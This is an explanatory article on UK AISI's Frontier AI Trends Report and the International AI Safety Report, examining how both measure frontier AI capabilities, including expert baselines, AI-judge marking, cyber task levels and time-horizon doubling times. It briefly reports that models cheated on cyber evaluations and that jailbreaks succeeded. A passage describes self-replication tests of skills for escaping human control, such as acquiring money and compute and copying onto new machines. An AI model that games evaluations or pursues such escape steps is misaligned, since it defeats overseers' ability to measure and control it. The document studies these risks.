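# Government monitoring reports on frontier AI capabilities

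## What the reports are, who writes them and how they began

Government monitoring reports on frontier AI are recurring public documents about what the most capable AI systems can do and how fast that is changing. There are two main series. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems itself, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* (the Trends Report) on 18 December 2025. An international group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews research that others have published. It has had two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter reports, called Key Updates, between them. Both series go back to the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

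### Models, agents and tests

Both series are about frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text, images or other data and can do many kinds of task, such as answering questions or writing code. Training adjusts a vast number of internal connection strengths, called weights or parameters, to improve the model's outputs. Many developers keep the weights private and offer the model only through an online service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reserves the term "open-source" for models whose developers also release the code and training data, though many people use the two terms loosely.

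The simplest way to measure a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers can give to one model after another. Early benchmarks were mostly lists of questions. Much of the newer evidence concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on a user's behalf, such as finding a fault in a program, changing the code and checking that it now runs. Engineers turn a model into an agent by building a scaffold around it, which is software that gives the model tools, such as web search, and may break the work into smaller parts. The model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. Every token takes computing power, so testers usually set a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may process in one attempt.

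A better scaffold or a bigger budget can therefore raise an agent's score even when the model has not changed. AISI acknowledges in the Trends Report that it may underestimate what models can do at their best, partly because it does not always build a special scaffold for a test or allow as much computing power as a model could use. It added in a blog post in the summer of 2026 that raising the budget cap also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

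### Why governments wanted an account of their own

When AISI's future chair arrived in Whitehall in June 2023, the British technology ministry employed one AI researcher, the chair recalled in AISI's *Fourth progress report*. A ministry with one researcher has little choice but to rely on what AI companies tell it, and the companies have commercial reasons to keep much of what they know private. By the time the report came out in May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical staff.

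British policy at the time made the gap more awkward. The government had not introduced new AI legislation because it held that premature or overly broad rules could damage innovation. But it took the risks seriously, and in October 2023 it published an official analysis of them, with an assessment by the intelligence services. It needed a way to learn more before legislating, and the chair described building that capacity as AISI's core work. The institute's early mission, preserved on Policy Commons' *AI Safety Institute* page, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

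The second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before they act.

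AI developers faced the same difficulty in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies tested their new models before release and could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

A monitoring report can only partly ease the dilemma. Testers can measure what a model does on a set of tasks before or soon after its release, but they cannot measure as quickly what criminals, laboratories or employers will do with it. Bengio and colleagues also warn of an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. The reports therefore shorten the wait for evidence about capabilities much more than the wait for evidence about harm, and policymakers cannot judge danger from a steep capability chart alone.

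### From Bletchley to the second edition

Two agreements at the Bletchley summit led to the two series. According to AISI, 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on AI safety and agreed to an international review of the scientific literature on AI risk. This review became the *International AI Safety Report*. A smaller group of 11 countries agreed with the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to collaborate on safety evaluations. The British government also launched AISI at the summit, which had begun as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Two years later, the Trends Report drew on the safety evaluations.

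| Date | Publication | Produced by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, interim edition | Bengio's group | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI |
| 20 May 2024 | First public test results | AISI | Publicly available models, tested in April 2024 |
| 29 January 2025 | *International AI Safety Report*, first full edition | Bengio's group | Capabilities, risks and risk management, with a broad scope |
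| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | Bengio's group | New capabilities and what they imply for risks |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Bengio's group | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 18 December 2025 | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | AISI | Two years of tests on more than 30 systems |
| 3 February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report*, second full edition | Bengio's group | As in the first, but narrowed to risks at the frontier |

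The two publications of May 2024 came out just before a second summit, in Seoul. The interim review brought together representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. AISI said the review was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. AISI's own results were much more limited, covering a single month with nothing yet to compare them to. Its staff had tested publicly available models on cyber security, chemistry and biology, their ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards. In some areas the models could supply knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses, and in others they struggled. Even basic "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, worked on them.

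For the next year and a half, AISI published little that a reader could use to follow progress over time. It occasionally reported on individual models. In November and December 2024, for example, it reported on evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it had carried out with its American counterpart before the models were released. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a post that accompanied the report in December 2025, says that AISI had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, and that it was going public because of the pace of development.

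Other parts of the government gave more political reasons for the report. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists transparency, public trust, cutting through "hype and misinformation" and showcasing the institute's technical work. It also says the report will inform policy decisions and guide work with developers. The press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, promised "hard numbers" for a debate that lacked rigorous evidence. The Trends Report is a publicity document for AISI as well as a scientific one, though this does not make its figures wrong.

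Bengio's group found that one report a year was too slow. In the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), Bengio wrote that significant changes could occur within months, "sometimes weeks", and that short updates would cover the most important of them between full editions. The first update deals mainly with capabilities. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025), covers how companies, researchers and governments try to manage the risks, and adds little to the series' record of AI progress.

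The second full edition appeared shortly before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on what they call "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left the broader concerns to other efforts, including a new UN scientific panel on AI. They also added forecasts and scenarios, drawing on new work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Their evidence stops before December 2025, so the Trends Report came out too late for them to use.

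### Who controls the text

AISI is part of the government, and it chooses its tests, runs them and writes up the results itself. Until 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government broke up DSIT on 22 July 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. The *AI Security Institute* page on the government website now lists AISI under the Cabinet Office, though the footer of AISI's own website still named DSIT in early December. That autumn, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

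Ministers have also shaped what AISI studies. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the minister said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, which were serious risks with security implications, not freedom of speech or bias. The Trends Report follows that remit closely. Much of it covers cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, and the possible loss of human control over AI, along with safeguards and some studies of AI's effects on society.

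AISI presents combined results, does not label models or companies, and withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks to prevent misuse. It tells readers not to treat the Trends Report as a forecast or a comparison of developers. These choices are defensible for a body that works on weapons-related questions and gets early access to some models from their developers, but they mean that outside researchers cannot rerun most of the tests or tell which company's model set a given record.

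The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* and holds the copyright, and the 2026 edition gives a DSIT contact address. According to a statement by the report's Office of the Chair, the secretariat is in AISI and provides operational support. But the list of contributors shows that the secretariat has nine people from AISI and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec with which Bengio is affiliated.

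The writers, led by Bengio, "jointly had full discretion" over the content and do not answer to the secretariat for it. Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on a draft, as do other reviewers, but only as advisers. Governments have no power to approve the text line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. The writers make no specific policy recommendations and state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

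AISI publishes one series and helps to run the other, so the two are less separate than their methods suggest. Bengio's group can include AISI's published studies in its review. The Trends Report also uses outside evidence, relying on data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the non-profit METR to estimate how far open models trail closed ones. When both series report the same trend, it is worth checking whether they rely on the same source.

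### Has there been a second Trends Report?

AISI wrote in December 2025 that it aimed to publish "regular editions", but did not say how often. By early December 2026, it had not published a second. Its list of blog posts up to late October 2026 includes no second edition, and on 2 December its website banner still linked to the first.

AISI has published updates on single topics instead. In May 2026 it returned to the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, and in July to the gap between open-weight and closed models. Reports on individual models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came out separately. The latest update, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), is about whether people can still catch AI agents doing something undesirable. AISI published it on 2 December with a summary for general readers,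 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026).

Topic updates reach readers sooner than a yearly volume would, which matters when progress is fast, but they cover the field unevenly. The Trends Report covers models released up to October 2025. Several follow-up posts have updated its cyber security results. The list of posts up to late October shows no new scores for the chemistry and biology question sets, on which models had already overtaken people with doctorates.

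## Test scores measured against human experts

AISI's Trends Report describes models as better than experts at chemistry and biology, and as able to complete expert-level tasks in cyber security. AISI measured the two differently. In chemistry and biology, it gave human specialists the same questions as the models and compared each model's score with the specialists' score, which it calls the expert baseline. In cyber security, it sorted tasks by the experience a person would need to do them and recorded how often models succeeded at each level.

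AISI chose these areas because of the harm that misuse could do. Knowledge that helps a legitimate laboratory may also help someone make a weapon, and skill at finding weaknesses in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, explain how AISI was writing its questions in 2024. Staff started from risk models, which describe who might cause harm and what they would need to know, and revised them with government experts as results came in. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but it does not produce a fair sample of scientific work, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of how useful a model would be in the rest of biology.

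### Questions for people with doctorates

AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. They cover experimental design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge of the field. The questions are open-ended, and answers are typically 100 to 400 words long. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer them to multiple choice because they are closer to how people use chatbots and because a model cannot reach the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. AISI also tries to avoid questions that a simple web search would answer or that might be in a model's training data.

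An AI model marks the answers, because having experts read them all would be too slow and expensive. AISI gives the model the question, the answer and marking guidance written by experts, and tells it to rely only on the guidance. The model returns one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer. AISI (2024) was already using AI judges for some of the results it published that May, and compared their grades with those of human markers on a sample of answers where it thought this necessary.

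Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe fairly thorough checks. When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts typically grade 50 of its answers in each set. AISI then calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between markers on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Finished sets typically reached 0.75 to 0.90. AISI also compared how generously experts and AI judges marked, and found no sign that the AI judges favoured their own outputs.

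Those are good results for long free-text answers, but they date from 2024, and the strongest models in the Trends Report came later. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn that a judge may grade a weaker model's answers accurately but not a stronger model's. In the Trends Report, AISI gives no agreement figures for the newer models, though it says that checking its AI judges "remains a significant focus".

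AISI publishes less about the experts. They had doctorates in relevant subjects or what it considers equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. They scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. AISI does not state how many people took part, how long they had or whether they could search the web. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that experts with ample time and web access might represent the upper limit of human ability, while novices in a hurry are closer to an average user working without AI. Pay can also affect scores. When AISI offered a base rate per answer and a bonus for correct ones, some participants gave a brief, wrong answer whenever a question looked too hard. There is no evidence that this lowered the 38% or the 48%, but it is a good reason to want more detail on how AISI obtained them.

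AISI staff also try out prompts and tools on practice questions, separately for each model, and use the best combination in the final test. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen defend this as a way to estimate what a highly skilled user could get out of a model, though they concede that it is a compromise. That estimate is the right aim for a security test, but it means AISI compares a carefully prepared model with people who, as far as its published account shows, had no such preparation.

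AISI separately reports scores on the questions in each set about troubleshooting, which means working out what went wrong in an experiment. The specialists scored 44% on these questions in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested did. Because these questions come from the same two sets, the results do not independently confirm the overall scores.

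Another test pairs photographs, for example of equipment or cultures, with questions a beginner might ask about them. Models did not outperform the specialists on this test until the second quarter of 2025, and then on only two of the three types of task.

AISI summarises these results by saying that the best systems are up to 90% better than experts at "providing troubleshooting support for wet lab experiments", meaning experiments in labs where people handle chemicals and biological material. The tests measured the quality of written answers to set questions. AISI ran separate experiments with novices to study whether such answers help people doing lab work.

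### How a low baseline enlarges the lead

AISI reports most of these results as relative scores, dividing the model's score by the experts'. On the biology questions, the best models reached 1.6, or 60% above the experts. The experts scored 38%, so the models scored about 61%. For troubleshooting, AISI reports a lead of almost 90% over a baseline of 44%, which implies a score of about 84%.

When the models' lead is expressed as a percentage of the experts' score, the same gap in points looks bigger if the experts scored lower. In biology the models were about 23 percentage points ahead of the experts. If the experts had scored 64%, as they did on one of the photograph tasks, the same gap would have been a lead of only about 36%. The experts' score also limits how large the lead can be, because no model can score more than 100%.

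| Test | Experts' score | When a model first scored higher | Lead of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | 163% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 | 108% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Mid-2024 (first of the two subjects) | 127% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | Mid-2024 (first of the two subjects) | 163% |
| Photograph tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Second quarter of 2025, on two of the three | 138%, 108% and 56% |

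A perfect score on the easiest photograph task would be 56% above the experts' score, a smaller lead than AISI reports for a biology score of 61%, so ranking the leads across tests makes no sense.

The biology and troubleshooting results are much further apart when measured by marks lost than by relative scores. In biology, the experts lost 62% of the marks and the best models lost 39%, a reduction of a little over a third. In troubleshooting, the experts lost 56% and the best models lost about 16%, a reduction of roughly 70%, which is about twice as large as in biology.

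AISI prints the baselines next to its charts, so readers can convert these comparisons to percent correct, but they can't do so from the summary alone. The converted scores still show rapid progress. In 2022 the best models scored 40% below the biology experts, or about 23% correct, and three years later they scored 61%.

METR (2026) notes that comparing models with humans helps researchers generalise to entirely new tasks, but that many such comparisons stop being useful once models are very good. For a government worried about misuse, it is useful to know when a model overtakes a specialist. It is harder to see what the government should do differently when the lead grows from 60% to 80%.

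### Laboratory plans marked by AI

AISI uses long written tasks to test whether a model can plan, which short questions do not test. In these tasks, the model has to write step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink set out the method in *Long-Form Tasks* in December 2024. They expected a perfect answer to take a human expert several hours, compared with a few minutes for an ordinary question.

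Experts write a marking scheme with levels from 0 to 10, though the Trends Report gives the range as 1 to 10. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it, and the AI judge works upwards until the plan fails a level. A plan that scores less than 5 lacks an essential component and would not work as written. AISI calls a plan that scores 5 or more "feasible". In the 2024 method, the judge marked every plan ten times and AISI took the median score.

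Under this scheme, plans of very different quality can get the same score. Pencharz and colleagues give the example of two plans that both score 2 because each lacks the same critical item. With that item, one would have scored 3 and the other 8. To separate such plans, the researchers also award points for individual items. AISI's Trends Report shows only the main score, so a sudden jump over the feasibility line may mean that a new model has corrected a single omission.

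The AI judges were also too generous at first. In a test case about the genetic engineering of a plant, human experts checked a small sample of the plans that the judge had called feasible, and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. This was mostly because the marking scheme required a particular named component, and the judge tended to accept a generic one. The experts applied the scheme strictly, though Pencharz and colleagues wondered whether this requirement mattered much to a plan's success. They also list worse problems. The judge occasionally credited a plan with information that was not in it, could not check facts, and marked down valid methods that the scheme's writers had not thought of.

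For the Trends Report, AISI had an independent check because it had tried selected plans in a real laboratory and found them workable. This is better evidence than any agreement between markers. AISI does not state how many plans it tried or how it selected them. It dates the first feasible plans to late 2024.

The comparison with people is less clear here than for the question sets. In 2024 Pencharz and colleagues listed the lack of an expert baseline among the method's limitations. A year later AISI reported that models write such plans, called protocols, better than people with doctorates, and its summary chart has a line for the experts. But AISI does not give the experts' score on these tasks or describe who they were. The evidence that models write workable plans is stronger than the evidence that they write better plans than experts.

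AISI also found limits when models had to carry out a longer task themselves. In a computer-based DNA design task, models with access to databases and specialist software became good at finding the pieces they needed. They still struggled to complete the design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

### Four levels of difficulty in cyber security

Marking is much simpler in cyber security. In most of AISI's narrower tasks, a model has to break into a small, self-contained system and find a "flag", a short piece of hidden text. AISI needs no AI judge because it only has to check whether the model returned the right text. However, a model may get the flag by a shortcut. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that AISI manually reviews the records of its published tests to make sure that cheating has not inflated the scores.

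AISI places each task at one of four levels. It did not give the number of tasks at each level in the Trends Report, but it did for a selection of 70 that it used in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Level | Person who could do the task | Tasks in the 2026 selection |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of cyber security | 18 |
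| Apprentice | Someone with one to three years' experience | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with three to ten years' experience, or a specialist in one part of the field | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with at least ten years' experience | 8 |

In late 2023, models completed apprentice tasks in less than 9% of attempts. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models averaged 50%, according to AISI. A model first completed an expert task in the second quarter of 2025.

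AISI defines an apprentice inconsistently, as someone with less than one year of experience in the report's summary and one to three years in the glossary. The glossary is probably the better guide, since AISI used the same range again in July 2026. The difference affects the meaning of the headline result, because completing half of the tasks suited to someone in their first months on the job is a more modest achievement than completing half of those suited to someone in their third year.

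The levels also have no expert baseline of the kind AISI used in biology. They are labels for how much experience a task calls for, and AISI does not report how often real apprentices or experts succeed at the tasks. A success rate of 50% at apprentice level therefore does not mean that a model is as good as an apprentice, or half as good. The heading of one chart in the AISI report nevertheless says that models perform cyber tasks as well as technical non-experts, though the chart shows only how models scored on tasks at each level. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that human experts have been timed on over a third of the tasks, but AISI uses those times to estimate task length.

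The report's list of milestones also needs careful reading, because it describes when models were beginning to succeed at each level. AISI describes a rise from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to expert-level tasks in 2025, but models failed more than nine in ten attempts at apprentice tasks in late 2023 and were "just beginning" to complete expert tasks in 2025.

The scores probably understate what the models could have done. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of development tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. AISI lists such underestimates among the report's limitations and notes that it often lacks the access to train a model further. This matters to anyone who wants to know the most a model can do, but it does not resolve the doubts about human baselines, which concern how skilled the people were.

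### What the error bars and trend lines leave out

Models do not give the same answer every time, so AISI normally had each model attempt each task ten times. If it succeeded three times, its success rate on that task was 0.3. AISI then averaged the rates over all the tasks and drew an error bar around the average, using the standard error:

standard error = standard deviation of the task success rates ÷ √(number of tasks)

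If the success rates have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error with 280 questions is 0.4 ÷ √280, or about 2.4 percentage points. With the eight expert-level cyber tasks in the 2026 selection, it would be 0.4 ÷ √8, or about 14 points. More attempts at the same eight tasks would give a better estimate of a model's performance on those eight, but a better estimate of its performance on similar tasks would require more tasks. AISI's advice not to read much into small differences between points is therefore especially important at the expert level.

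The formula covers only the error due to chance in which tasks are in the set. It does not cover errors in the human baseline. If another group of specialists had scored 43% in biology instead of 38%, the models' lead would have been 41% instead of 60%, but the error bars on the models' own scores would have been no wider. The formula also does not account for a judge that is consistently too generous or too strict, and would treat that judge's mistakes as being as precise as correct marks. AISI also states that it treats each task as independent. If several questions test the same piece of knowledge, a model that has it will get them all right, and the true uncertainty is larger than the error bar.

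In 2025 AISI published one statistical method for assessing the reliability of AI judges and another for test results with a layered structure, such as those from grouped tasks. It used the simpler formula in the Trends Report, except where noted in a caption. That is reasonable for general readers, as long as they do not take a narrow error bar to mean that the comparison with experts is equally precise.

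Most of the charts have a best-so-far line, which connects the highest score that any tested model had reached by each date. The line shows what someone with the best available model could do, which matters to a security agency. Because it can only rise or stay level, it doesn't show when a new model does worse than an old one. It also doesn't show the spread between the best model and the rest.

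Models can get worse at some tasks even as their average score rises. A footnote in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer of 2026, reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Someone who relies on a model for one particular job could therefore find that the new version is worse at it.

Picking the highest score also favours lucky results. If five equally good models each have an independent random error of about 5 points, the highest of their scores will on average be about 6 points above their true level. The effect should be small with hundreds of questions and ten attempts at each. It could be larger for the expert-level cyber tasks, where a single success can move the line.

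The dates on the charts may bias the trend in the opposite direction. AISI plots each model at its first release date, but for some models released before 2025 it tested a later checkpoint, a version saved further into the model's development. If the later version was better, the chart makes the early models look stronger than they were at release and later progress look slower. AISI acknowledges this in the report's appendix and also warns that scores in controlled tests may not carry over to real settings, where delays, costs and the difficulty of fitting a model into existing systems matter.

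### Self-replication tasks

AISI also tracks whether models have skills they would need to escape human control. One is self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. AISI's RepliBench has 20 tests of this skill, and the Trends Report gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two frontier models had success rates above 60%.

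The tests are simplified versions of tasks a model would face in the real world, such as passing an identity check for a financial service or buying computing power. AISI warns that passing the tests does not guarantee success in the real world. The average also combines easier and harder stages. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines.

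A real attempt would need every stage to work without anyone noticing. A model with an independent 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. The rise from 5% to 60% is therefore better evidence that models are improving at the separate skills than that they could combine them. The rise is not evidence that a model would try, and AISI had not seen any model do so spontaneously.

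### The scores AISI updated in 2026

AISI has kept its cyber scores more up to date than its others. In March 2026, its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that the best models could complete apprentice tasks frequently and expert tasks occasionally. A month later, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

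The 73% is not directly comparable with the earlier results in the Trends Report because the test conditions differed. For the practitioner and expert tasks, AISI averaged five attempts per task and let the models process up to 50 million tokens in each. It had tested the older models on the easier levels with ten attempts and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI found that models solved around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. The larger token budget may therefore explain some of the apparent rise since 2025, but hardly all of it, because no model had completed an expert task before April 2025.

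By May 2026 the narrow cyber tasks were becoming too easy. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time at the longest ones, even with the 2.5 million token cap. It concluded that some of the latest models were at the limit of what the tasks could measure, which researchers call saturation. AISI said it was developing harder tests, including simulated networks with active defences.

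AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no new results for the question sets, the laboratory plans, the photograph tasks or the self-replication tests. Two biology posts published that day are instead about whether developers can make open biological models safer by removing some of their training data, and whether AI agents can rebuild published biological software from limited information.

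## Task length and doubling times

By May 2026 some models were solving nearly all of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which left their percentage scores little room to rise. A scale based on task length has no fixed ceiling, because testers can add longer tasks. METR introduced such a scale in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. AISI applied METR's method to its cyber tasks and found that time horizons were doubling roughly every eight months, according to the Trends Report's summary.

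A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks in human time, not how long a model can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

### From experts' times to a doubling time

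Testers first need to assign each task a length. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cyber security to attempt the task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. The professionals have about five years' experience on average but no prior knowledge of the project. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

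Next, the testers run the model on each task several times. METR makes six attempts per task, and its staff check for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of tokens.

The testers then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. METR uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that it works with the logarithm of task length. Going from 10 minutes to 20 therefore counts as the same step as going from five hours to ten. In a simplified form, METR's formula is:

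probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. It equals h ÷ 4^(1/β), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

Finally, the testers plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

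horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m ÷ D)

D is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale this curve is a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than the alternatives METR tried. The fit is a good reason to summarise past growth with an exponential, but the method doesn't guarantee that the growth will continue.

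### An hour at 40%, or half an hour "reliably"

AISI's Trends Report and the *International AI Safety Report* appear to disagree about the length of software tasks AI can complete. The Trends Report says that by mid-2025 the best models could complete software tasks of at least an hour more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The *International AI Safety Report*, published a few weeks later, says that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

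The length of task a model can handle depends on how often it has to succeed. METR's first figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, quoted on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve in log task length that fits both figures has a slope (β) of about 0.8 and predicts success rates of 66% on one-hour tasks, 39% on four-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks. A model with this curve would be fairly reliable on half-hour tasks and could still average only a little over 40% on a mixture of tasks that take an hour or more.

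This shows only that the two statements are compatible. AISI used its own software tasks and relied on experts' estimates of their length, so its 40% success rate may not lie on METR's curve. The Trends Report's summary is also easy to misread. It says the most advanced systems "can" complete software tasks of over an hour, though they fail more often than they succeed. The success rate appears only further down, in a list of milestones.

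The more useful threshold depends on what someone wants the model to do. An employer who leaves an agent unattended may find even an 80% success rate too low. An attacker can often try again, though repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. If they were, five attempts with a 40% chance each would succeed at least once 92% of the time. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps only with that last group.

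METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other. However, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, a gap of about two and a half doublings. At a doubling time of four months, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about ten months after they reached 50%.

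### AISI's changing estimate for cyber security

According to the Trends Report, the best models of early 2023 had a 50% chance of completing cyber tasks that would take an expert under ten minutes. By mid-2025, the best models had the same chance on tasks that would take more than an hour. AISI describes its eight-month doubling time as "an estimated upper bound", meaning that progress was probably at least that fast. The summary omits this qualification and says that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". The doubling refers to task length. A task that takes a person twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard, and a model that can do it is not twice as good in any general sense.

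According to AISI's May 2026 post on the speed of cyber progress, its November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, its internal estimate was 4.7 months, at 80% success and with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. This later estimate covers the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models to work through a problem step by step before answering.

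The starting date probably explains some of the change, which AISI calls an acceleration. The chart in the Trends Report begins in 2023, when progress may have been slower. METR's January 2026 estimates also vary with the starting date, with a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). The drop from 8 months to 4.7 is therefore consistent with faster progress after late 2024, but it does not mean that the speed of progress nearly doubled between November and February.

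The two rates soon produce very different time horizons. AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The table illustrates how a 16-minute horizon would grow at each rate, but it is not a forecast.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | About 9 hours |

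Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI wrote in May that it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it did not publish a new doubling time that included them. In the summer, AISI put the 80% horizon of current frontier models at roughly two hours under the same token cap.

AISI announced no newer doubling time in the posts it listed between then and 26 October 2026. The 4.7-month figure is still the latest doubling time that AISI has expressed in months, and it describes progress before Mythos Preview. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between leading open-weight models and the cyber frontier, which is about one to one and a half doublings at that rate.

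### How far to trust the 4.7 months

The data on how long tasks take humans are an obvious weakness. AISI relied on experts' estimates for the cyber tasks it had not timed, which were up to two thirds of the total. It had only a few human times for the six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more. METR has the same problem, with measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of that length.

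Errors in the human completion times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If every task took people half as long as the testers thought, every model's horizon would be half as long, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this on METR's data by treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between individual experts would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

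Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Suppose that AISI's short tasks have accurate times but its estimates for longer tasks are twice as long as they should be. A horizon that seemed to grow from 16 to 94 minutes in a year would really have grown to 47, and the true doubling time would be 7.7 months instead of 4.7. Errors can also make growth look too slow. ErnestScribbler points out that METR's harder tasks may have gone to stronger experts, which would make those tasks look too short. Nobody outside METR can test this without more data on who did which task. More timed attempts at the long tasks would also greatly improve AISI's estimate.

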